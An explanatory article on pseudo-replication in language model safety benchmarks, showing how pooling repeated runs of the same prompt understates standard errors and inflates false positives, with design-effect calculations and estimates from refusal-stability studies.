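# Pseudo-replication in language model safety benchmarks: why repeated runs of a prompt are not independent observations

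## Prompts, runs and independent observations

Pseudo-replication is the statistical error of counting correlated measurements as independent observations. In language model testing, it usually happens when an evaluator gives a model the same prompt several times and then calculates the uncertainty of the result as though each answer were independent evidence about the model. This makes the result look more precise than it is, and a chance difference between two models can be mistaken for a real one. The term comes from ecology, where it dates from 1984, and the ecologists' reasoning applies to prompts almost unchanged.

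### How a safety benchmark works

A safety benchmark measures how often a language model gives harmful answers. An evaluator assembles a set of prompts, typically requests that a model ought to refuse, and the model answers them. A judge, often a second language model with a written rubric, scores each answer as safe or unsafe. The evaluator then averages the scores into one figure, such as "12% unsafe".

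*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) followed this procedure with more repetition than most. Larsen put 876 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. A judge sorted the answers into refusals, partial answers and full compliance, so anyone who wants a safe-or-unsafe score must first decide how to count the partial answers. Each model answered each request 20 times, which produced 70,080 responses to only 876 different requests.

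A benchmark has n prompts, and the evaluator runs each one K times. A run is one response to one prompt, together with its score, so the total number of scores is N = nK. For one of Larsen's models, n is 876, K is 20 and N is 17,520. The per-prompt rate is the probability that the model's response to a given prompt is unsafe, and the average score over that prompt's K runs estimates it.

Evaluators repeat prompts because a language model's output normally depends on chance. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software picks one. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes this as a weighted random choice. A setting called temperature adjusts the weights. Raising it gives unlikely tokens more of a chance, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token. On a borderline request the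 model may therefore refuse in one run and comply in the next. Larsen found that for Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's open models, a single run agreed with the verdict from many runs 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. Repeating prompts is a sensible way to handle this variation, but problems arise when the analysis counts the repeated runs as independent observations.

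At temperature zero, all K runs of a prompt should in principle be identical, but they often differ because of rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition matters. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers, and that size depends on how busy the server is. The user cannot see or control any of this. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) gives the same explanation and warns that the effect can invalidate a benchmark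 protocol that ignores it.

How often this happens depends on the number format. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test in which one 7-billion-parameter model answered mathematics problems, always taking the top token. Over 90% of the examples diverged at some point in a common 16-bit format, compared with 2.2% in a 32-bit format. A divergence in wording matters much less than a change of verdict, since two refusals in different words are both refusals. Larsen counted verdicts and found that 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts, depending on the model, changed label at least once in five runs at temperature zero. Of the 81 prompts whose label changed for one model, at least 9 changed because of judge noise alone.

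Evaluators can now remove the randomness from repeated runs. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for the serving software SGLang, with an average slowdown of about 34%. With that mode on, temperature at zero and an equally repeatable judge, five runs of a prompt give the same score, so the last four add no information. Ordinary runs at higher temperatures add more information than a copy but less than a new observation, and the statistical question is how much they add.

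### Where the usual formula assumes independence

A benchmark average is an estimate, and another set of prompts and runs would have given a slightly different one. The standard error is the typical size of that chance variation. A 95% confidence interval runs from about two standard errors below the estimate to about two above it. If many evaluators built intervals this way from fresh data, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

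Suppose 12% of model A's responses are unsafe and 9% of model B's. The p-value for this comparison is the probability of a gap at least that large if the two models were equally safe. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. A false positive is a significant result where no difference exists, and the convention is meant to limit false positives to 5% of comparisons between equally safe models. The confidence interval and the p-value both depend on the standard error. If the standard error is too small, the interval is too narrow, the p-value is too low, and false positives become more frequent than the nominal 5%.

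For a share p of unsafe answers among N scores (this p is a proportion, unrelated to the p-value), the textbook standard error is √(p(1−p)/N). Its derivation is short. Each score is 1 for unsafe or 0 for safe, and such a score has variance p(1−p). The variance of an average of N scores is

(1/N²) × (sum of the N variances + twice the sum of the covariances of all pairs)

where the covariance of two scores is positive if they tend to go together. When the scores are independent every covariance is zero. The bracket then shrinks to N·p(1−p), one N cancels, and the square root is the textbook formula. So the assumption of independence sits in the division by N, where it is easy to overlook, because the formula contains no term that would remind anyone of the missing covariances.

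Two runs of the same prompt violate the assumption of independence. If the first run of an unfamiliar prompt is unsafe, the model probably tends to fail on that prompt, so the second run is likely to be unsafe too. For randomly drawn prompts, the covariance between two runs of the same prompt equals the variance of the unsafe-response rate across prompts, which is zero only if every prompt has the same rate.

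Repeated runs of a prompt are independent in one sense, which causes much of the confusion. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, grants that repeated completions in fresh contexts may be "conditionally independent draws" from the model's output distribution. Tosses of one coin are likewise independent once its bias is fixed. But an evaluator who draws four bent coins from a large bag and tosses each five times has 20 tosses and only four coins from which to judge the bag. Here the coins are prompts and the tosses are runs. Counting tosses is right if the claim concerns one particular coin, but claims about a model's safety usually concern the wider population of prompts. Lin's example of the error is a study that analyses 1,000 completions as 1,000 independent participants and reports artificially narrow confidence intervals.

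### The origin of the term in ecology

Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, introduced the term with an experiment on rotting leaves. A researcher wants to know whether maple leaves decompose at different speeds at depths of one metre and ten metres in a lake. He places eight nylon bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth, retrieves them after a month and runs a significance test. A significant result is good evidence that the two spots differ, but it is no evidence about the two depths, because he sampled only one spot at each depth and two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. Hurlbert regards the bags as measuring instruments and the places where the researcher puts them as the experimental units.

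Hurlbert formally defines pseudo-replication as testing for an effect with "an error term inappropriate to the hypothesis being considered". The error term is the estimate of chance variation that a test compares with the observed difference. In the lake example, it reflects variation among bags at one spot, but the hypothesis calls for variation among spots. Hurlbert adds that the fault lies in the combination of a design with an analysis. Eight bags at one spot are a fair way to learn about that spot, and five runs of a prompt are a fair way to learn about that prompt. An evaluator who has kept the scores for each prompt can therefore repair a faulty analysis without running the model again.

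Hurlbert reviewed 176 experimental studies from 1960 onwards and found pseudo-replication in 27% of them, or 48% of those that used inferential statistics. *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?* later surveyed studies from 2011 to 2016 in which researchers treated pregnant animals and measured the offspring. Only 22% had genuine replication, 46% had pseudo-replication, and 32% gave too little information to tell.

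Later authors moved the definition away from field experiments. Millar and Anderson, in *Remedies for pseudoreplication* (2004), define pseudo-replication as the failure of an analysis to incorporate "the true structure of randomness present in the data". Their definition is meant for studies that mix fixed and random factors. The levels of a fixed factor are chosen because they are of interest in themselves, such as the two models in a comparison, while the levels of a random factor, such as prompts, represent a larger population. An analysis of such a study is pseudo-replicated if its statistical model misspecifies the random factor or leaves it out. Lazic, in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (2010), defines it more simply as treating correlated observations as independent. His definition is the easiest to apply to benchmarks, though the same calculation counts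 as pseudo-replication under all three definitions.

Schank and Koehnle, in *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem*, accept that the doctrine of pseudoreplication raised important concerns at the start, but object that it had received very little critical analysis despite its influence on ecology and animal behaviour research. The covariance terms in the formula above do not depend on whether the doctrine is a good rule for judging manuscripts.

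### From animals to prompts

Lazic gives an example in which a researcher measures two rats ten times each, and the quantity measured has a population mean of 50. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from 32.9 to 40.2 and a p-value of about 0.0000003 against the true mean, so the researcher would confidently reject a correct hypothesis. Averaging each rat's measurements first, and then analysing the two averages, gives an interval from −46.3 to 119.4 and a p-value of 0.287. That interval is nearly useless because two rats reveal so little about a population. Measuring the same rats more times would tell the researcher more about those two animals, but it would make the wrong interval even narrower and leave the right one about as wide. Weaker correlations than the one in this example can also produce many false positives. Lazic cites a comparison in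 which a within-group correlation of 0.30 raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 37%.

Biologists distinguish biological replicates, which are separate animals or samples, from technical replicates, which are repeated measurements of the same one. Bell (2016), in *Replicates and repeats*, shows how a paper can blur the two, using three experiments that all report n = 7. One measured seven mice once each. Another used three mice but measured one of them five times, so that mouse dominated the average. The third took its seven values from two mice, and Bell concludes that its n is 2 and that the paper should give no p-value for it. Not everyone uses "replicate" for both kinds. Lazic reserves the word for independent observations, whereas Vaux, Fidler and Cumming (2012), in *Replicates and repeats*, use it for non-independent ones when they warn that replicates cannot properly test a hypothesis.

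Repeated runs of a prompt in a safety benchmark are like repeated measurements of one animal. The table below shows invented results for n = 4 prompts with K = 5 runs each, where 1 marks an unsafe answer and 0 a safe one.

| Prompt | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Estimated per-prompt rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 20% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
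| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 80% |

Ten of the 20 scores are unsafe, so the average is 50%. The four scores in the first column are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and their average is also 50%. Of the other 16 scores, 14 repeat the first score in their row. The two exceptions, one for prompt B and one for prompt D, add information because they show that the model is less consistent on these prompts than a single run would suggest.

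A sixth run of prompt C would almost certainly be unsafe, so it would add little information. A fifth prompt might behave like A or like C, and more runs of the existing four would not show which. Almost all the uncertainty about the model's average over harmful requests in general comes from this variation between prompts. The textbook formula gives a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/20), or about 11 percentage points, with N = 20, and 25 points with N = 4. The spread of the four per-prompt rates gives about 24 points, so the N = 4 figure is close to correct.

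## How pooling runs makes results look more certain

For the four invented prompts, the textbook formula gave a standard error of about 11 percentage points, but the correct value was about 24. The size of this mistake depends on how many runs each prompt has and how similar those runs are to each other. A short calculation turns these two quantities into a correction factor.

### Variance between prompts and within them

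Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, treat a benchmark score as the result of two random steps. The first step draws the prompts, and each prompt i has its own probability p_i of a correct answer, drawn from an unknown distribution. In the second step, the model answers each prompt K times. Statisticians call this a hierarchical model. The mathematics is the same if p_i is the probability of an unsafe answer.

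Let μ be the average of p_i over the whole population of prompts, which is what the evaluator wants to know. The score of a single run can differ from μ because the prompt is an unusually easy or hard one, and also because the model wavers on that prompt and happened to go one way. The law of total variance states that these two contributions add up:

variance of a single-run score = between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance

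The between-prompt variance is the variance of the rates p_i across prompts. The within-prompt variance is the variance of one run's score on prompt i, p_i(1 − p_i), averaged over prompts.

The four invented prompts had rates of 0, 0.2, 1 and 0.8. If these are the true rates and the population consists of such prompts in equal parts, the average rate is 0.5. The squared distances from that average are 0.25, 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09, so the between-prompt variance is their mean, 0.17. The values of p_i(1 − p_i) are 0, 0.16, 0 and 0.16, so the within-prompt variance is 0.08. The two variances add up to 0.25, the variance of any 0-or-1 score with an even chance of each.

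The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, is the between-prompt share of the total variance, here 0.17/0.25 = 0.68. It is also the ordinary correlation between the results of two runs of the same randomly drawn prompt.

### The design effect

Averaging the K runs of one prompt leaves that prompt's rate where it was and divides only the within-prompt variance by K. The average for one prompt therefore has variance between + within/K. The n prompts are independent draws, so averaging over them divides everything by n:

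true variance of the average = (between + within/K)/n

Zhang and colleagues prove this formula and draw the practical consequence. More prompts shrink both terms, while more runs shrink only the second.

An evaluator who pools the runs takes the total variance of one score and divides it by the number of scores:

pooled variance = (between + within)/(nK)

This divides the between-prompt variance by nK, although the evaluator drew only n prompts. The true variance divided by the pooled one is

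(K × between + within)/(between + within) = Kρ + (1 − ρ) = 1 + (K − 1)ρ

and this ratio is the design effect. The term (K − 1)ρ accounts for the covariances that the textbook formula leaves out: every run has K − 1 companions from the same prompt, and its correlation with each of them is ρ.

The term "design effect" comes from survey research. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Kish, who in 1965 defined it as the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance that a simple random sample would have given. Standard errors and confidence intervals grow with the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 4 means that the correct interval is twice as wide as the pooled one. If some prompts have fewer valid runs than others, the average number of runs per prompt is a reasonable approximation for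 K.

When ρ = 0, every prompt has the same failure rate, as it would for a model that failed 10% of the time regardless of the prompt. The design effect is then 1, and pooling is correct. When ρ = 1, all runs of a given prompt get the same verdict, as happens at temperature zero with fully deterministic software. The design effect is then K, and the pooled standard error is too small by a factor of √K.

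Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the same split of the variance for language model evaluations in general and warns that a standard error pooled over all answers is inconsistent, because "multiple answers to the same question would violate the assumption of independent draws". An inconsistent estimate does not converge on the right value, however much data is collected. As the benchmark grows with K fixed, both the pooled and the correct standard errors shrink, but the correct one remains larger by the square root of the design effect.

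### How many independent observations the runs are worth

Suppose a benchmark has 100 prompts with 10 runs each, 10% of responses are unsafe, and ρ is 0.6. The total variance of a score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, of which 0.054 is between prompts and 0.036 is within them. Pooling the runs gives a standard error of √(0.09/1,000), or 0.95 percentage points, but the correct standard error is √((0.054 + 0.036/10)/100), or 2.4 points. The pooled 95% confidence interval for the unsafe rate is therefore about 8% to 12%, when it should be about 5% to 15%.

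The design effect here is 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4. Dividing the 1,000 runs by 6.4 gives an effective sample size of about 156, meaning that about 156 independent single-run scores would estimate the average equally well. The 900 extra runs therefore add only as much information as about 56 new prompts. Further runs of the same prompts would add very little, because the effective sample size can never exceed n/ρ = 100/0.6 ≈ 167.

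Repeated runs can add little information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated each item ten times, and the ten ratings of an item carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

Pooling can overstate certainty even when responses to the same prompt are only weakly correlated, if each prompt has many responses. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, put 350 prompts to eight model variants under three guardrail conditions and analysed the 8,830 responses as independent. The correlation within prompts was only 0.171, but with about 25 responses per prompt, it produced a design effect of 5.15 and an effective sample size of about 1,716. The published intervals were therefore roughly 2.3 times too narrow. The paper discloses all this, and its main effects kept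 their direction when tested at the level of prompts.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests the formula on data from 16 models, each given 99 recent programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompt templates. It estimates uncertainty by resampling whole problems and then runs within them. For the typical model, the interval from this method was 2.05 times as wide as the pooled one, close to the factor of 1.99 implied by the design effect at the median correlation of 0.744. Both figures apply to claims about new problems of the same kind. For a claim about those 99 problems alone, the pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should have been.

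The effective sample size is a number chosen to match one variance to another, not a real count. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls its use in a binomial formula a first-order heuristic and prefers a model that lets the rate vary from prompt to prompt. Kaur also gives an example of a published result that lacks the numbers needed for any correction. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 describes a test with 328 prompts and five responses to each, 1,640 in all. On four prompts, the model gave a response that scored as more harmful than a reference refusal. The rate by prompt is therefore 4 out of 328, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Readers cannot work out the share of responses that were harmful, which is a different quantity, because the card gives neither the number of harmful responses nor ρ.

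### False positives

A significance test divides the observed difference by its standard error and compares the result with a threshold, which is 1.96 for a 5% test. Pooling runs as if they were independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of √(1 + (K − 1)ρ), the square root of the design effect, where K is the number of runs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. This has the same effect as lowering the threshold by that factor. With five runs per prompt and ρ = 0.6, the threshold is effectively 1.06, and about 29% of tests would find a significant difference when none exists, instead of the intended 5%.

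The table continues the example of 100 prompts with a 10% unsafe rate and ρ = 0.6, and uses the normal approximation. Standard errors are in percentage points.

| Runs per prompt | Pooled standard error | Correct standard error | Effective sample size | False positives in a nominal 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 100 | 5% |
| 5 | 1.34 | 2.47 | 147 | 29% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 2.40 | 156 | 44% |
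| 20 | 0.67 | 2.36 | 161 | 58% |
| 100 | 0.30 | 2.33 | 166 | 80% |

The false-positive rates apply when an evaluator tests one model against a fixed rate, for example to see whether it differs from a ceiling of 10%. They also apply when an evaluator compares two models on separate prompt sets, if K and ρ are the same for both, because pooling then understates both variances by the same factor. They do not apply to two models tested on the same prompts, where the error can shrink or reverse. *Who Gets Named* (2026) warns that a design effect would correct its comparisons between models in the wrong direction.

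More runs per prompt produce more false positives, because the pooled standard error keeps falling towards zero while the true one levels off at √(between/n), about 2.3 points here. Any set of 100 prompts will be slightly harder or easier than the population it came from, and with enough pooled runs, that chance difference becomes statistically significant in practically every test. An evaluator who responds to a borderline p-value by pooling more runs of the same prompts can therefore expect a significant result eventually, even if there is no real effect.

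Education researchers have studied the same mistake in trials where whole schools are assigned to a teaching method but pupils are analysed as if each had been assigned separately. In *Correcting a Significance Test for Clustering*, Hedges derives an expression for the false-positive rate of the uncorrected test and supports it with simulations. With five schools in each group, 20 pupils per school and a correlation of only 0.1, a nominal 5% test gave false positives 25.3% of the time. The simple calculation used for the table gives 25.0% for that case, so it is accurate enough even with only ten clusters. Using a stricter significance level does not solve the problem, because a nominal 1% test gave false positives 13.3% of the time, which is a larger relative increase.

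Hedges also shows that the uncorrected test uses too low a threshold for significance. In a t-test, the threshold rises above 1.96 when there are few independent values, and pooling inflates the count of those values. In Lazic's example of the two rats, the pooled test used the threshold for 20 values, about 2.1, while the threshold for two values is 12.7. The error is small for a benchmark with hundreds of prompts but can be large for a harm category with five.

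### What extra runs can gain

Repeated runs reduce the true standard error only up to a point. Miller calculates the limit for an example where the per-prompt rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The between-prompt variance is then 1/12 and the within-prompt variance 1/6, so ρ is 1/3. With K runs per prompt, the variance of the average is (1 + 2/K)/3 times its value with a single run. Two runs cut it by a third, four by a half and six by five ninths, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Pooling six runs as if they were independent would suggest a cut of five sixths, which exceeds that limit.

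On any benchmark, this reduction can be at most 1 − ρ, the within-prompt share of the variance. In Miller's example, a third of the variance lies between prompts, so repetition can remove up to two-thirds. It can remove much less when most prompts get the same verdict on every run. Zhou and colleagues found that about 80% of their programming problems had either five passes or five failures. Unlimited repetition could have narrowed the confidence interval by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. They ran the models at a temperature of 0.3, and a higher setting would probably have produced more within-prompt variance for repetition to average away.

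Zhang and colleagues ran four open models 50 times per prompt on four tests of reasoning and instruction-following. Using all 50 runs instead of a single answer at temperature zero lowered the standard error by 9% to 50%, depending on the model and test. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, the standard error for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.95 to 0.68 points. The textbook formula, which treats all 65,950 answers as independent, would have given 0.14 points.

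Setting the temperature to zero removes the within-prompt variance, but Miller advises against it unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature. In a true-or-false test with rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model at temperature zero always gives its more likely answer, so a rate of 0.3 becomes 0 and a rate of 0.7 becomes 1. The between-prompt variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single run at the normal temperature. The evaluator gains no precision and can no longer gain any by repeating prompts. The average may also change. If the rates are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, it rises from 2/3 to 3/4.

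### Related questions and repeated runs

The most striking figures in Miller's paper concern a different kind of dependence. Some benchmarks ask several questions about one text, or put the same question in several languages. Miller handles such groups with clustered standard errors, which add back the covariances that the textbook formula omits. For every pair of scores in the same group, the method multiplies the two deviations from the overall average, and the sum of these products enlarges the variance if scores in a group tend to be high or low together. Applied to results from Anthropic's models, the method gave these standard errors:

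| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Naive standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The ratios are square roots of design effects, so the same algebra applies. But each group contains different questions about one passage, or translations of one problem, so the ratios do not measure how similar a model's repeated answers to a single question are.

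Later papers do not always distinguish repeated runs of a prompt from different questions about a shared passage. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, correctly cites Miller's warning about pooled answers and connects it with Hurlbert's pseudo-replication and Kish's design effect. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, cites Miller for the claim that accounting for "repeated sampling of the same item" can make standard errors more than three times larger. That figure comes from DROP, where the cause was shared passages. The library does treat repeated runs correctly, by resampling whole groups. A factor of three is also quite possible for repeated runs, but it depends on the number of runs per prompt (K) and the correlation between them (ρ). At ρ = 0.6, the pooled standard error is too small by a factor of 1.3 with two runs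 per prompt and 3.5 with twenty.

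## How much safety scores vary between prompts and between runs

Evaluators need some idea of ρ for safety scores to know how far to trust a pooled result. Larsen does not report ρ for the repeated refusal tests mentioned earlier, but gives enough detail to estimate it roughly.

### How often a verdict changes

Larsen combined 491 requests from AdvBench with 385 from HarmBench, after removing near-duplicates. The models were Google's Gemma 3 12B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and two from Alibaba, Qwen 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model answered every request at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each. A seed determines the software's random choices, so a new seed means a new run. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, then labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

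A prompt flips if its runs do not all get the same label. The table gives the percentage of prompts that flipped, according to the October 2026 revision of the study.

| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |
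| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |

Flips became more common at higher temperatures, though for Qwen 3 8B the rate hardly changed above 0.3. A model can flip more often without becoming less safe on average. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) ran 90 prompts up to 100 times each on four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. Between temperatures 0 and 0.8, the average failure rate changed little for three of the models and fell from about 8% to 3% for the fourth, GPT-OSS 20B. That fall may have little to do with safety, because Broadwater counted incoherent text as a failure, and it made up most of this model's failures at temperature 0.

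Flip rates from different studies are hard to compare because they rise with the number of runs. A prompt with an unsafe rate of 1% will flip in about 5% of five-run tests and 18% of twenty-run tests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) ran each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times at temperature 1. Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests, compared with 1.6% in a single run at temperature 0. Some of the harmful answers may be judging errors, because a judge that wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000 would flag at least one for 63% of prompts. An unsafe rate as low as one in 10,000 matters a great deal to a company serving millions of users, but it hardly affects a benchmark average or ρ.

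Most of the prompts that flipped in Larsen's study did so only occasionally. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 runs share the most common label, and only 6.7% to 12.0% of prompts were unstable, depending on the model. Many of these concerned copyright. When Larsen sorted prompts into kinds of harm by keyword, 89.3% of the 112 copyright prompts were unstable, compared with 22% of the 118 on hacking and none of the 15 on self-harm. These figures need some caution because the unstable prompts on copyright, hacking and misinformation add up to about 132, more than the highest total Larsen reports for any model (about 125). Some prompts may match more than one set of keywords. Still, a benchmark made up of copyright requests would probably have a much lower ρ than one about self-harm.

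### A rough value for ρ

Developers seldom publish the numbers needed to calculate ρ. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures on frontier models, Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, found none that reported how much responses to the same prompt depend on each other.

Two studies report correlations between responses to the same prompt. The audit of sycophancy in Gemini found 0.171, and *Who Gets Named*, a study of when language models name individuals, found 0.258. In both studies, the responses to a prompt came from several models. Differences between the models make those responses less alike, so these values probably understate ρ for repeated runs of a single model.

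Larsen's results for two-way scoring, averaged over the four models, allow a better estimate of ρ. If partial answers count as unsafe, 17.8% of prompts flip, and on average 3.2% of a prompt's runs disagree with its majority verdict. All the disagreement comes from the prompts that flip, where it averages 18% of runs. If a share m of a prompt's runs disagree with the majority, the variance within that prompt is m(1 − m). The average of this variance over all prompts depends on how evenly the disagreement is spread among the prompts that flip, but it must lie between about 0.020 and 0.028. The models' refusal rates, which range from 78.5% to 92.5%, imply an average total variance of about 0.139. Within-prompt variance is therefore about 14% to 20% of the total, and ρ, which is one minus that share, is about 0.80 to 0.86.

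If partial answers count as safe, the same method gives about 0.65 to 0.75. The unsafe rate is then much lower, which reduces the total variance more than it reduces the variance within prompts. Larsen published neither range, and both are approximate.

At values like these, for most prompts a model either refuses nearly every time or answers nearly every time, so runs of the same prompt mostly give the same result. At ρ = 0.8, Larsen's 17,520 runs per model give about as much information as 1,080 independent single-run scores, not much more than the 876 from running each prompt once.

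The estimate mixes four temperatures, and ρ should be higher at temperature zero and may be lower at temperature 1. The estimate also comes from small open models that fail fairly often, so it may not hold for models that rarely fail. Such a model's failures could be concentrated on a few prompts, which would make ρ high, or spread over many, which would make it low. Kaur cites a case in between from the model card for Claude 2, where the model went wrong in about half of its sampled responses to one of the four flagged prompts.

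### Variation that comes from the judge

Some of the variation between runs comes from the judge, which may label the same text differently each time. Larsen isolated this effect using prompts to which a model gave five identical responses at temperature zero. The judge, Haiku, ran at its default temperature of 1 and gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama 3.1 8B and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Those 9 prompts make up 11% of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature zero. But if Haiku were equally inconsistent on all 876 prompts, judge noise alone would cause about 51 flips for Qwen, compared with one or two of the 45 for Llama.

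A judge's individual verdicts can change between runs while its average score barely moves, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of language models as judges in general, 44.7% of the variance in scores was noise between repeated judgements of the same question. But *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for conversations that include images, reports that average scores barely moved when the same judge scored the same outputs three times. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts changed in reruns at temperature zero, but the changes nearly cancelled out, and the difference that the study set out to measure moved by only 0.01 to 0.06.

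Changing the judge has a different effect, because a lenient judge is lenient in every run. Larsen used a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, to label the responses of two of the models. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of responses, but both labelled most responses as refusals, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62. On the same responses from Llama 3.1 8B, the flip rate was 32% with the second judge and 27.3% with Haiku.

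*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) kept the judge model fixed and varied only the wording of its instructions. HarmBench results for copyright differed by as much as 39.6 percentage points between wordings, while those for harassment did not change. Some of the instability that Larsen found in copyright prompts may therefore reflect how hard the answers are to judge.

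Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, compared several sources of error on part of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The choice among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and repeated judgements of the same response accounted for less than 0.5%. Messing did not collect new responses from the models, so the second figure does not measure how much the models' answers vary between runs. An interval based on one judge can therefore be too narrow even if the evaluator handles repeated runs correctly, and adding runs or prompts will not remove that judge's consistent bias.

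### How many runs it takes to label a prompt

Larsen also asked how many runs per prompt an evaluation needs. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen drew small samples from each prompt's 20 runs and checked whether the sample's majority label matched the majority label of all 20. A single run matched for 92.5% of prompts, three runs for 95.1%, five for 96.3% and ten for 97.8%. Larsen therefore recommends at least three runs. These percentages are slightly inflated because each sample is compared with a set of 20 runs that includes it.

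These results help someone who wants to list the requests that a model mishandles and so needs the right label for each prompt. They do not show how many runs a benchmark average needs. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of failing on every prompt. A single run will contradict the majority verdict for about 30% of prompts, but the average over many prompts will still be correct, at about 30% unsafe. If the evaluator instead runs each prompt 20 times and keeps only the majority verdict, the reported unsafe rate will be below 5%. Evaluators should therefore average all the runs directly, without a majority vote. Even then, extra runs add little precision when ρ is high. At ρ = 0.8, three runs per prompt reduce the standard error by only about 7% compared with one.

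### Mathematics and creative tasks

Models may be less consistent on tasks where they have not had the same training to refuse. In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 105 mathematics problems in two languages and with two styles of instruction, running each combination three times at temperature 0.7. Of the 12 single-run leaderboards, 10 put at least one pair of models in a different order from the three-run result.

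A leaderboard of eight models can change even if the runs are not unusually noisy, because the models form 28 pairs and a single close pair can change the order. The correlation between runs ranged from 0.48 to 0.86 and averaged 0.68, which is within the rough range for safety scores when partial answers count as safe. Models in the GPT-4 family changed their answer on about 35% of problems, while xAI's Grok-4 did so on about 10%. Averaging three runs reduced the reported standard error by only 5%, whereas three independent runs would have reduced it by 42%.

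Creative tasks can produce much more variation, depending on what the evaluator measures. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle. They worded the request in ten ways and ran each version 100 times per model. Repeated runs accounted for 10.6% of the variance in the originality of the ideas and 33.7% of the variance in their number. Those totals include differences between models. Without them, ρ for a single model is about 0.82 for originality and 0.31 for the number of ideas. Because ρ can vary this much between scores of the same responses, a value taken from another benchmark may be far off.

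### Estimating ρ from a pilot

An evaluator can instead estimate ρ from a pilot with at least two runs per prompt. Let p̂ be the share of a prompt's K runs that are unsafe. The calculation has three steps:

1. Average p̂(1 − p̂) over all prompts and multiply by K/(K − 1). This gives the within-prompt variance. The multiplication is necessary because a few runs tend to understate how much a prompt's results vary.
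2. Calculate the sample variance of p̂ across prompts and subtract the within-prompt variance divided by K. This gives the between-prompt variance. Without the subtraction it would be too large, because the observed rates also contain noise from the runs.
3. Divide the between-prompt variance by the sum of the two variances to get ρ.

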